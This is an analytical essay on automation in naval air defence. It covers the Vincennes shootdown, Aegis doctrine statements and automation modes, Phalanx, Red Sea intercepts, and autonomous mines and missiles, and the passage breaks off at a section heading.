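The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. It had climbed steadily from take-off, stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, and transmitted the correct civilian code throughout.

Rogers had the force commander's agreement to shoot at 20 miles, but he waited because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he would expect from a fighter. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. He learned of the possible threat less than four minutes before he fired, and for most of that time he was watching the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment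 across the combat information centre.

The crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. The captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it was not heading for his ship and was giving off no radar signals, and two of his sailors thought it was a civilian flight. People could therefore judge the aircraft correctly from similar data, though Sides was neither in its path nor fighting gunboats.

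### Where the F-14 and the dive came from

Fogarty traced the mistaken F-14 identification to a setting on the console that displayed aircraft's replies to the ship's electronic challenges. When the airliner took off, the identification supervisor selected it on his display and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen followed the airliner, but the area from which the console accepted replies stayed over the airfield. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground probably answered the challenge. The supervisor saw a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s and announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

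The main Aegis system never attached that code to the airliner. But the supervisor's console probably did receive a real military reply, and its design made it easy to assign the reply to the wrong aircraft. The equipment therefore probably contributed to the crew's error. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the reply area follow the selected aircraft.

The reported dive is harder to explain. The report came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called out the contact's range and altitude. His own display would have shown the airliner climbing. Two Navy medical officers, one of them a psychiatrist, suggested "scenario fulfillment," meaning that he was so sure an F-14 was attacking that his mind rejected figures that did not fit. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have misread the display, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. One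 supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but according to the tapes, it passed through that altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

The large screens in front of Rogers and the officer who advised him on air defence could not show altitude in real time, but the officer, who sat beside Rogers, could have checked it on his own display. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. This is the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

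Rogers had also moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him, leaving the post that would normally check such reports to a less experienced officer who had not finished qualifying. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought this had removed a double check, although he did not think Rogers could have foreseen it.

The radio warnings did not help either. The crew sent some on a military frequency and some on the international distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening to the distress frequency. He also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

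The false account soon reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal corridor. The tapes later showed that both statements were false. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to rely on several sincere witnesses who gave the same wrong account.

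### Did the errors cause the shootdown?

The three officers who signed the official record disagreed about how much the crew's two mistakes affected Rogers's decision to fire. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the Aegis data, he "might not have engaged". Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought neither mistake mattered much.

Crowe argued that nothing in the sensor data clearly ruled out an F-14. Even without the false code, the crew would have called the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" and treated it the same way. The aircraft's civilian code proved little, since an attacker could transmit one as a disguise. Its true altitude of about 13,000 feet was also low enough for an attack. He pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types.

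Crowe was probably right about the code and less convincing about the altitude. A climbing aircraft can still attack, but a dive towards the ship looks far more like an attack. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Crowe himself suggested that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, which implies he thought the information could matter.

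Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone, but Crist sent the air defence adviser a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain. Such a letter is private and not meant to affect an officer's career. Crowe argued that the publicity made this impossible and that the officer was not culpable. The Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, had the letter withdrawn. Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

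Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because its gunboats had started the fighting and its controllers had let an airliner fly into the fighting. Iran argued that the United States had acted recklessly and illegally, and took its case to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, according to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, puts the payment to the Iranian victims' families at $61.8 million. The United States paid it *ex gratia*, without admitting legal liability.

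### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

Both Fogarty and Crist asked the Navy to study how stress affects crews on ships like Vincennes. For about nine years, the Office of Naval Research ran a programme on the subject called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, who worked on a TADMUS training system, trace the programme to Stark as well as Vincennes.

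*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports an earlier analysis of how captains and tactical action officers reach decisions. In 87 per cent of the steps they took to understand a situation, they matched it to something they had seen before. In another 12 per cent, they put together a story to explain the evidence. When they chose what to do, 94 per cent of the time they picked a known tactic that fitted the rules of engagement.

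These figures can support arguments for or against automation. If officers mostly recognise a pattern and apply a planned response, software could do much of the same work. But the cases that go badly wrong may well be among the few that fit no familiar pattern or fit a misleading one.

Teams of experienced officers in simulated missions also made mistakes much like those on Vincennes. They confused track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered an aircraft as descending when it was climbing. Some formed an early view of a contact and kept it despite new information. It therefore seems unlikely that the Vincennes crew was unusually careless.

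The researchers then built a new display for the captain and the tactical action officer. They designed it to support decisions, not automate them, so it filtered the data very little. It plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, with an arrow to show whether it was climbing or descending. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current view of a contact, along with the assumptions behind that view. On Vincennes, such a panel could have shown Rogers the steady climb and the civilian code as evidence against an attack.

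Eight expert teams tested an early version of the display. Each team ran two simulated peacekeeping missions with it and two without, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The missions involved many ambiguous contacts and gave teams little time. With the display, teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify what was happening, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats.

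These results from a small experiment are encouraging, and they bear more directly on Stark than on Vincennes. A crew that takes more defensive action against real threats is less likely to do nothing while a jet attacks. None of the three measures covered how often a team fired at a harmless aircraft. Morrison and colleagues hoped the panel of evidence would help prevent such mistakes, but they could not test each part of the display separately.

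The programme also developed training. Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* describes a short course of two and a half hours of computer lessons on decisions, half an hour on teamwork, and two and a half hours of simulated missions. After each mission the team reviewed its own mistakes, and a replay showed everyone what had really happened. Such a replay would have been useful to the Vincennes crew, who remembered a climbing airliner as diving.

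Johnston and colleagues report that earlier experiments had found benefits from the training and the display separately. In 1999 they were testing the two together, and planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. They had struggled to get observers to agree on how well a team performed. Any comparison between officers and software would face the same problem, since somebody has to decide which decisions were good before counting them.

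### What each side concludes

People who want more automation can make a strong case from Vincennes. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew misidentified it and wrongly reported that it was descending. A program reading the main Aegis data would have made neither mistake, and it would not have been distracted by a jammed gun or books falling off desks.

People who want to keep the decision with officers reply that even correct data did not identify the aircraft. Iranian military aircraft had transmitted every kind of code and sometimes followed airline routes. A program would have needed a rule for such a contact. If the rule had been to fire at any unidentified aircraft from Bandar Abbas that ignored warnings and came within ten miles, the program would have shot down Flight 655 even with perfect data. A rule to hold fire on any climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have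 saved the airliner, but an attacker who learned of the rule could have exploited it.

Choosing a rule also means deciding how likely an attack is to begin with. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Only two challenges went to airliners, while 125 went to Iranian military aircraft. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one of the region's control centres in a single week that July. A crew that judged by these challenges would expect a warplane, and a programmer who used the same records would build that expectation into the software.

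The Vincennes case is stronger evidence for using software to check facts than for letting software fire. A computer can easily detect that an officer has reported a descent while the radar shows a climb. A warning at that moment might have saved 290 lives, though it would not have shown Rogers whether the pilot meant to attack.

### What other captains could learn

Any captain who has to decide whether to fire is weighing two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an aircraft is attacking, *L* the loss from holding fire if it is, and *W* the loss from firing if it is harmless. Firing does less expected harm when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as:

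*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If all lives count equally and the death tolls of 1987 and 1988 are typical, *L* is 37 and *W* is 290. The captain should then fire only if an attack is at least 89 per cent likely. If a successful attack would instead sink the ship and kill 300 sailors, the threshold falls to 49 per cent. The real numbers are uncertain, and no captain does this sum with only a minute to decide, but it shows how much the threshold depends on the harm a captain expects from each mistake.

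A captain who compared the two cases could reasonably decide that shooting is safer for his own career and adopt a much lower threshold for firing. Brindel lost his career after his ship held fire, while Crowe concluded that Rogers, who fired, "did what his nation expected of him".

That comparison is a little unfair to the Navy. The board criticised Brindel for letting his ship's readiness "disintegrate" as well as for failing to fire, and he was in his cabin while the jet approached. Rogers was at his post with a crew that Fogarty judged adequately trained, asked for his superior's agreement, and waited longer than he had to. A navy that punished poor preparation and forgave honest mistakes could have reached the same two results. With only two cases, neither an outsider nor another captain could tell which principle the Navy was following.

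There is some evidence that captains noticed what happened to Brindel. Fogarty listed the human factors that affected the decision on Vincennes, "not the least of which was the thought of the Stark incident". Rogers had more than Brindel's career to think about, since 37 sailors had died on Stark. But the new rules, the warnings about the holiday weekend and the memory of Stark all made him more likely to fire.

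Automating the decision to fire would not remove this pressure, because somebody would still have to choose how close an unidentified aircraft may come before the ship fires. A captain who fears being blamed as Brindel was will probably choose a longer distance.

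## Aegis and Phalanx: software that fires under conditions set by the captain

On an Aegis ship, the captain can set in advance how close an unidentified aircraft may come before the combat system acts. The Navy calls such a rule a doctrine statement. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes these statements as if-then rules that sailors enter at a console. A computer called Command and Decision then checks radar contacts against them.

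A statement can use only what Aegis measures or the crew has entered. Montgomery, a Navy commander, lists the usable facts: a contact's position, height, course and speed, how close it will pass, its reply to the ship's electronic challenge, the identity the crew has given it, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. A captain who wants the software to react to hostile intent must therefore describe how hostile intent would look on radar.

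### A doctrine statement in plain words

The Navy does not publish its statements. The following one is invented, with plausible numbers, for a destroyer near a hostile coast. If a contact in the air

- is flying lower than 100 metres and faster than 200 metres per second,
- is on a course that will bring it within 2 km of the ship,
- is coming from the direction of the hostile coast, and
- has given no friendly reply, and nobody has labelled it friendly or neutral,

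then fire two missiles at it and alert the tactical action officer.

Under this rule, the system would not fire on airliners, which fly that low only near a runway and are much slower there. It would, however, fire on a friendly fighter returning at low altitude with a broken transponder, the device that answers the challenge. It would also fail to fire on a ballistic missile falling from high altitude, a propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres per second, or a cruise missile heading for a tanker 5 km away. The crew could write more statements to cover these threats, but a minimum speed low enough to include the drone would also include helicopters.

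Each new statement can also conflict with the others. Twenty statements make 190 pairs, and a crew has to know what the ship will do when a contact meets the conditions of both statements in a pair. The Aegis operators Montgomery interviewed did not fully trust the system to fire by itself, partly because they did not understand how the statements interact.

### Who writes the statements and who switches them on

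In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes the procedure after visiting the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia and interviewing its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. Months before a deployment, a board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis drafts the statements, considering the ship's likely missions and the weapons it may face. The board then makes recommendations to the ship's captain, who approves the final set.

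Only the captain may activate the statements, unless the captain delegates this power in writing to the tactical action officer on watch. Crews group statements into packages. One kind is for times when the watch can examine each contact, and another is for attacks with more missiles than the watch can handle. Galluch had arranged his own so that one button would activate everything he needed if "World War III starts".

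Each statement applies one of three degrees of automation, and a crew can also fight with no statement active at all.

| Mode | What Aegis does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the contact | Works through the engagement and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Also calculates part of the firing solution, which is how to hit the target | Makes the final decision and fires |
| Auto SM | Also carries out more of the steps before firing | Takes a positive action before the missile can leave |
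| Auto-Special | Fires at any contact that meets the conditions | Watches, and can stop the engagement |

In the first three modes, a person must decide to fire (a human "in the loop"), while in Auto-Special the software fires unless a person stops it (a human "on the loop"). A captain can mix the modes, for example by choosing Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which leave less time to respond.

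Another safeguard, the Fire Inhibit Switch, works outside the software. No voltage can reach the weapons unless someone inserts a key into the switch and turns it. A light shows red when the ship cannot fire and green when it can. When a ship arrives in a new region, the crew runs its statements with the light on red to see whether any local traffic would make the ship fire in peacetime.

Galluch's sailors showed Scharre a simulated engagement in each mode. In manual, they identified the threat and launched in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, Aegis launched the missiles within a few seconds of the tactical action officer turning the key to green. The officer immediately turned it back to red. In a final run, the crew destroyed their own missile in flight after Aegis had fired it.

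As this crew used the key, Auto-Special was less automatic than its definition suggests, because an officer still chose when the ship could fire. But the key enables the weapons as a whole, so an officer who turns it to green for one missile also lets the ship fire on every other contact that meets an active statement.

Crews rarely let the software fire automatically. Galluch said he was comfortable "driving around for months at a time with no active doctrine", as long as he had tested the doctrine and could activate it in seconds. Montgomery reports that the Navy deliberately puts a human step before every engagement. The operators she interviewed regarded the decision to use lethal force as the captain's.

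### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx, the gun that stood idle on USS Stark, is much simpler than Aegis. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* describes it as a last-ditch defence that engages threats very close to the ship. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. A crew can leave it in standby, let it track a target but require a person's permission to fire, or set it to automatic. In automatic mode, according to *CIWS Phalanx Tests*, it detects, tracks, evaluates and engages targets with no further human action.

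Phalanx judges a contact by its motion, including whether it is approaching, how fast, and whether it could still hit the ship. It does not read identification codes. Engineers set most of these criteria, and the captain mainly chooses when to apply them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. This is a fair description of Phalanx but fits Aegis less well, because Aegis crews rewrite their rules for each deployment.

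The gun's short range limits the harm it can do, but later versions can also fire at small boats, which usually have people in them.

According to Military Machine, a website about military equipment, the Navy responded to the attack on USS Stark by requiring ships in combat zones to keep Phalanx in automatic mode. If so, captains in those zones don't get to choose the mode themselves.

### How much time a crew has

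The argument for automatic fire is mostly about time. A ship's radar cannot see through the sea, so a missile flying just above the waves stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it is about

*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *h*₁ is the height of the radar and *h*₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. The figure 4.12 comes from the size of the Earth, with its radius increased by a third because the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards. A radar 20 metres up can see a missile at 5 metres from about 27.6 km. The missile then takes 92 seconds to reach the ship at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, or 32 seconds at 850 metres per second.

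Most of that time is already taken up. Suppose the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km away, the interceptor averages 700 metres per second, and the radar needs ten seconds to establish a firm track.

| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 | 32 |
| Less the missile's last 5 km | 17 | 6 |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 7 | 7 |
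| Less detection and tracking | 10 | 10 |
| **Left to identify and decide** | **58** | **9** |

With 58 seconds to respond to the slower missile, a crew can fire manually at the pace Scharre saw, but only just. The nine seconds available against the faster missile are too few for the cautious officer in Calfee and Rowe's model, who might spend 30 seconds on one decision. If the crew wanted to hit the missile 12 km away, to leave time for another shot after a miss, it would have about 25 seconds against the slower missile. Against the faster one, the deadline for firing would have passed nine seconds before anyone began to decide.

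These figures are favourable because they assume that the radar detects a small missile the moment it clears the horizon, with no jamming or wave clutter. Longer-range interceptors would not help by themselves. The SM-2, the main air defence missile on many Aegis destroyers, reaches up to 90 nautical miles in some versions, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy deploys Aegis destroyers*, but a ship relying on its own radar cannot use most of that range against a target below the horizon. A higher radar would help more, because from a helicopter at 300 metres the same missile would come into view at about 81 km, nearly tripling the warning.

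When several missiles arrive together, an officer also has less time to decide on each one. Spending ten seconds on each of six slow missiles would take 60 seconds, slightly more than the total time available. Galluch told Scharre that manual control worked well against one or two threats, but that a watch of ten or twelve people who were also fighting patrol boats and launching a helicopter could miss something. He wanted a person in the loop as much as possible, but accepted that an attack could overwhelm the crew.

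### What captains reported from the Red Sea

Crews of American destroyers had to make such decisions repeatedly from late 2023, when the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea. Some of the weapons were ballistic missiles, which arrive from high up at about five times the speed of sound.

The best-known figures come from a February 2024 CBS television programme, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, said that a destroyer captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a ballistic missile. Commander Justin Smith, captain of USS Mason, gave the same range and said his ship could detect the missiles one to two minutes before they arrived. Nieberg (2024) reports in *USS Carney had 'seconds'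 to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* that Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS Carney later put the process at nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish".

The officers were speaking to journalists and may not have been timing the same thing, but their remarks suggest that people were approving launches. If Auto-Special had been handling the ballistic missiles, the captain would only have had to decide in those seconds whether to stop it.

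Robertson also said that in that time his team asked whether the missile was coming towards them, whether they could reach it, and whether any sailors were on deck, where a launch could hurt them. Aegis can calculate the answers to the first two. None of the three questions concerns the attacker's intent, since a ballistic missile has no pilot and there is no innocent explanation for one heading towards a destroyer. An officer with only these questions to settle adds less judgement than one facing an unidentified aircraft.

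Captains also had to think about ammunition. By February 2024 the Navy had fired about 100 of its Standard missiles, which cost up to $4 million each, sometimes at drones worth about $10,000. Carney's crew worked out that they could shoot down some targets with the ship's gun instead. A doctrine statement can specify which weapon to use, but a captain deciding how many missiles to save has to judge how the campaign will go.

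In June 2025 a destroyer helping to defend Israel faced a less clear target. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026) describes how a drone circling off the coast descended several thousand feet and accelerated towards the ship. The crew made evasive turns to see what it would do, judged it hostile, and hit it with a missile less than a mile away, with a second drone close behind. Waiting gave the crew better evidence of whether the drone was hostile, but used up nearly all their safety margin.

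### The intercept by USS Gravely

On 30 January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. Four US officials said this was the closest a Houthi attack had come to an American warship (Bertrand, 2024, *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more.

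In *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, Lendon reports that Carl Schuster, a retired Navy captain, estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour, some four seconds from the ship, and that the gun fired for two or three seconds. At that speed a missile covers a mile in six seconds, so it may have been less than a mile away when it broke up. Schuster thought that about 2 per cent of the debris from such a slow missile might reach the ship. For a supersonic missile the figure could be 70 per cent, so Phalanx is a poor substitute for shooting the missile down earlier.

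A defence official declined to tell Military Times why USS Gravely's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). The public accounts also do not establish whether Phalanx was in automatic mode or a sailor gave it permission to fire. Automatic mode seems more likely because only a few seconds were left. Either way, the crew had the gun ready, unlike the crew of USS Stark.

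### The 2026 war with Iran

American ships came under heavier attack in 2026. The destroyer USS Spruance shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*). USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. fended off scores of Iranian missiles and drones (Hlad, 2026, *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*). According to CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the region, Iran attacked three destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 May with missiles, drones and small boats together, and hit none of them.

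That mixed attack resembles the situation for which Galluch had prepared his one-button package. Pulse's news report *US Navy destroys Iranian missile facilities following attack on ships* lists Phalanx among the weapons the ships used, but it is thin evidence and does not identify the gun's mode. Public information about the war consists mainly of counts of the weapons that ships destroyed. It does not establish whether any captain turned on Auto-Special, so outsiders can learn little about automatic fire from the largest recent test of these systems.

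### When the software or its users got it wrong

On 4 June 1996, during a joint gunnery exercise, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack jet with its Phalanx while the jet was towing a target, according to National Security Journal. The two airmen ejected and survived. The jet and the target were joined by a cable and moving on the same course at the same speed, so a gun that selects targets by their motion had little basis for distinguishing them. Everyone in the exercise knew that the jet was friendly, but Phalanx could not take that into account, so people were responsible for keeping the gun from firing until the jet was clear.

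The US Army had worse accidents with Patriot, a land-based air defence system that can also fire automatically. Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Scharre attributes the difference from Aegis to who wrote the rules and who applied them. Patriot's designers had fixed its rules years earlier, and its operators could choose only among a few modes. A 22-year-old second lieutenant, fresh from training, made the decision in the first of these accidents. Galluch had eighteen years of experience, including service on three other Aegis ships, when he took command of the destroyer USS Ramage.

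Scharre wrote in 2018 that Aegis ships had gone nearly thirty years without another accident like the one on USS Vincennes. That ended in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter with people in charge of the decision. The long record is also limited evidence that automatic fire is safe. If most captains sailed for months with no active doctrine, as Galluch did, the record mainly shows that Aegis is safe when it fires only on a person's order.

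Montgomery notes that rough air and coastal clutter can also make radar show contacts that do not exist and miss ones that do. The Navy keeps the error rate secret. A watch officer may recognise a false contact from experience of the area, but the software will treat it as real if it meets the criteria in a doctrine statement.

### Does the captain still decide?

Galluch says every Aegis firing results from "a conscious decision to fire a weapon", even in Auto-Special. The captain makes that decision in advance for a class of targets. On this view, a doctrine statement is a more exact kind of battle order.

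The procedure gives this view a good deal of support, since the captain approves the rule, chooses when it applies, and is usually aboard with an officer who holds the key. The view is less convincing for Phalanx, because there the captain only decides when to apply a rule that someone else wrote.

However, a captain who activates the invented statement above has judged that anything low, fast and heading for the ship is a missile, without judging the particular contact now on the screen. He may be right about almost every such contact and wrong about this one. A watch officer carrying out battle orders can notice that something is odd and hesitate. Aegis will not, so the person watching it has to, possibly within nine seconds.

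Scharre objects that nobody can foresee every case. John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army's review of the Patriot accidents, told him that "what nails you is the unexpected and the surprises". A test with the key on red shows how the statements react to peacetime traffic, but war will bring contacts the crew has never seen. An enemy will also look for gaps in a fixed rule and exploit them until a person changes it.

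A captain does not need to foresee every case, though. It may be enough that very few harmless contacts will meet the conditions and that the doctrine statement is active only briefly. Suppose a ship sees 200 harmless aircraft a day during a 180-day deployment, and one in 100,000 would trigger the statement. If the statement were always active, the ship would fire on a harmless aircraft about once in every three deployments. If the captain activated it for only ten hours per deployment, that would happen about once in 1,200 deployments. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much keeping the statement off until a fight is likely can reduce the risk of firing on a harmless aircraft.

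The calculation understates the risk of automation because the captain will activate the statement during a battle, when friendly jets fly low and fast and equipment breaks, so a larger share of harmless contacts will meet the conditions. Crews can reduce this problem by updating their settings. Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025) reports that, according to Cooper, USS Stockdale's sailors used analysis from shore to adjust the ship's radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before it went into danger. A captain who revises the conditions on the morning of a battle has much less to foresee than one who relies on rules from months before.

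Scharre thinks automatic weapons should be judged by how much damage they could do before someone stopped a failure, and not only by whether they err less often than people. On a crewed Aegis ship that might be one salvo, because an officer can turn the key and destroy missiles in flight. This is a good reason to accept automatic fire there but reject it on a ship with nobody aboard. When Scharre asked Galluch about running Aegis unattended, Galluch had no ready answer, then predicted "a Vincennes-like response" in the beginning. Error rates still matter, because a ship that holds fire too long can lose its crew.

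Montgomery thinks the Navy has become too cautious. She imagines USS Nitze sailing past a Chinese base in the South China Sea in peacetime, with the key turned off and an operator in the loop. The crew fires interceptors too late, and missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit the ship as the interceptors begin to climb. She argues that using people to make up for a system they do not trust becomes more dangerous as missiles get faster, and that the Navy should work on making the software predictable enough to trust. Her fictional scenario leaves out the risk that a ship with its key on green might fire by mistake beside a Chinese base.

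That risk depends heavily on the target. Almost nothing harmless flies at 850 metres per second a few metres above the sea, so a rule for firing at such missiles can be very narrow. These missiles also leave a crew the least time. A drone flying at 50 metres per second and a height of 100 metres comes over the horizon about 60 km away, nearly 20 minutes from the ship, and is much easier to confuse with something harmless. The case for automatic fire is therefore strong against the fastest missiles and weak against slow aircraft and boats, where an officer usually has time to check the target again.

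## Mines and anti-ship missiles that find their own targets

Navies have used moored contact mines, like the one that damaged USS Samuel B. Roberts, for well over a century. Nobody can stop such a mine from exploding when a ship hits it, whereas an officer on an Aegis ship can turn a key to stop the ship from firing. Navies have also built torpedoes, bombs and missiles that home in on a ship after launch, but they have been slower to trust weapons that search a wide area for targets.

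### The Hague rules of 1907

Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking merchant ships after the fighting ended. In 1907, governments meeting at The Hague agreed on Convention VIII, a treaty on automatic contact mines. Its preamble, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, concedes that it was "impossible to forbid" these weapons. The governments tried instead to reduce the danger to peaceful shipping:

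- A drifting mine must become harmless within an hour of the time when the person who laid it stops controlling it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

Each rule keeps a weapon from doing harm in a place its user did not choose. A mine drifting at two knots travels two nautical miles in the hour the treaty allows, but would travel 336 in a week.

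An anchored mine stays where the navy put it, so the law allows it to remain active for longer than a drifting one. The state that laid it must still take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and do all it can to make the mine harmless within a limited time. If the state stops watching the minefield, it must tell shipowners where the danger is as soon as military needs permit. It may not mine an enemy's coast solely to stop merchant ships, and after the war it must do all it can to remove its mines.

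The convention places duties on navies for mines they no longer control, but it does not require a person to approve each explosion. Such a requirement would have banned the contact mine, which lets a navy close a stretch of water without keeping a ship there. The duties address the harm that governments had seen, since a mine that has drifted into a trade route or outlasted its war is much more likely to sink the wrong ship than one lying off an enemy naval base.

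These limits are fairly weak. The treaty does not say how long a "limited time" is, and it applies only if every country in the war has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII* (Haines, 2014) finds that the treaty has not strictly applied in any war since. The treaty also leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, noise or pressure. But Haines concludes that it has influenced customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, for example, the International Court of Justice held that laying mines without warning to shipping broke the principles behind the convention.

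### Homing on a ship the crew has chosen

In the Second World War, Germany's Wren torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. U-boat crews dived immediately after firing so that it would not turn back on them. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that a crew fired a Wren only after finding an enemy ship. The homing device corrected errors in the crew's aim.

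The US Navy's BAT was a glide bomb that first saw combat in 1945. An aircraft's crew chose a ship and released the bomb, which then guided itself by radar. It had no engine, so it could glide for only minutes. If two ships were close together, the radar might follow the wrong one, but the bomb would still land near the ship the crew had picked.

Later missiles flew further, which made it more likely that another ship would be in the way. The Harpoon, an American anti-ship missile with a range of 67 nautical miles, has a mode for avoiding such ships. According to *Army of None*, the missile keeps its seeker off while it flies a zigzag course past them, and turns it on only when it reaches a point the crew has set.

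### CAPTOR, a mine that released a torpedo

CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", did much more on its own. The US Navy introduced it in 1979 to sink Soviet submarines. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes how it operated. A crew anchored the mine in deep water and activated it. The mine then listened with an upward-looking sonar, screened out surface ships, and compared the sounds it picked up with those of hostile submarines. If it found a match, it released a torpedo that homed in on the submarine.

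People chose where to lay a CAPTOR mine and what type of target it would attack, but there might not have been a submarine within a hundred miles when they did. CAPTOR had a published range of 8,000 yards (about 7.3 km), so it could attack within a circle of some 168 km², while a contact mine explodes only when a ship hits it.

Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argues that the risk of a mistake was extremely low because there was nothing civilian under the sea, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and would avoid them. This is mostly convincing for the deep ocean during the Cold War, but less so for a neutral country's submarine, whose captain would not have had the American charts.

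The Navy has retired CAPTOR but is buying a successor, Hammerhead, which carries a Mark 54 lightweight torpedo. *US Navy orders additional Hammerhead anti-submarine mine systems* (Naval Today, 2026) reports a $230 million order for more of the mines, running from August 2026 to late 2028. *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) puts the order at 188 mines, due by October 2028, and says they can work where communications are limited. Uncrewed underwater vehicles can lay them, so a minefield may no longer need a crew nearby at any stage.

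The Navy intends to use Hammerhead in chokepoints and contested coastal waters as well as the deep ocean, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* (2026). Several countries' submarines may use the same strait, and civilian underwater vehicles are more common than they were in 1979. Work's argument about CAPTOR is therefore less reassuring about Hammerhead, even if Hammerhead's sonar is better.

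### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, or TASM, entered service on American surface ships in 1982 and on submarines a year later. CSIS gives its range as 460 km, much farther than a ship's own radar could detect a surface target, so the crew depended on a helicopter or patrol aircraft to find the enemy.

The crew fired the missile along a bearing towards the enemy ship's estimated position. If its radar found nothing there, the missile flew a search pattern over the area the ship could have reached since the launch, and attacked a ship if it found one. The crew meant to hit a particular ship but could not be sure the missile would attack that one.

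The area to search grows quickly. If a ship's top speed is *v* and *t* is the time since somebody last saw it, the ship may be anywhere in a circle with an area of

*A* = π(*vt*)²

TASM flew at about three-quarters of the speed of sound, so it took around 30 minutes to cover 460 km. In that time a ship moving at 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 km². If the sighting was already half an hour old when the crew fired, the circle would cover about 9,700 km².

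Suppose there is one merchant ship for every 500 km² of sea. The smaller circle would contain about five and the larger one about 19. A missile that met ships in random order and attacked the first would have one chance in six of hitting the enemy in the smaller circle, and one in 20 in the larger. The traffic figure is invented, and a crew would try to route the missile around other shipping, but the chance of hitting the wrong ship depends a great deal on how old the sighting is.

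### Why the Navy withdrew it

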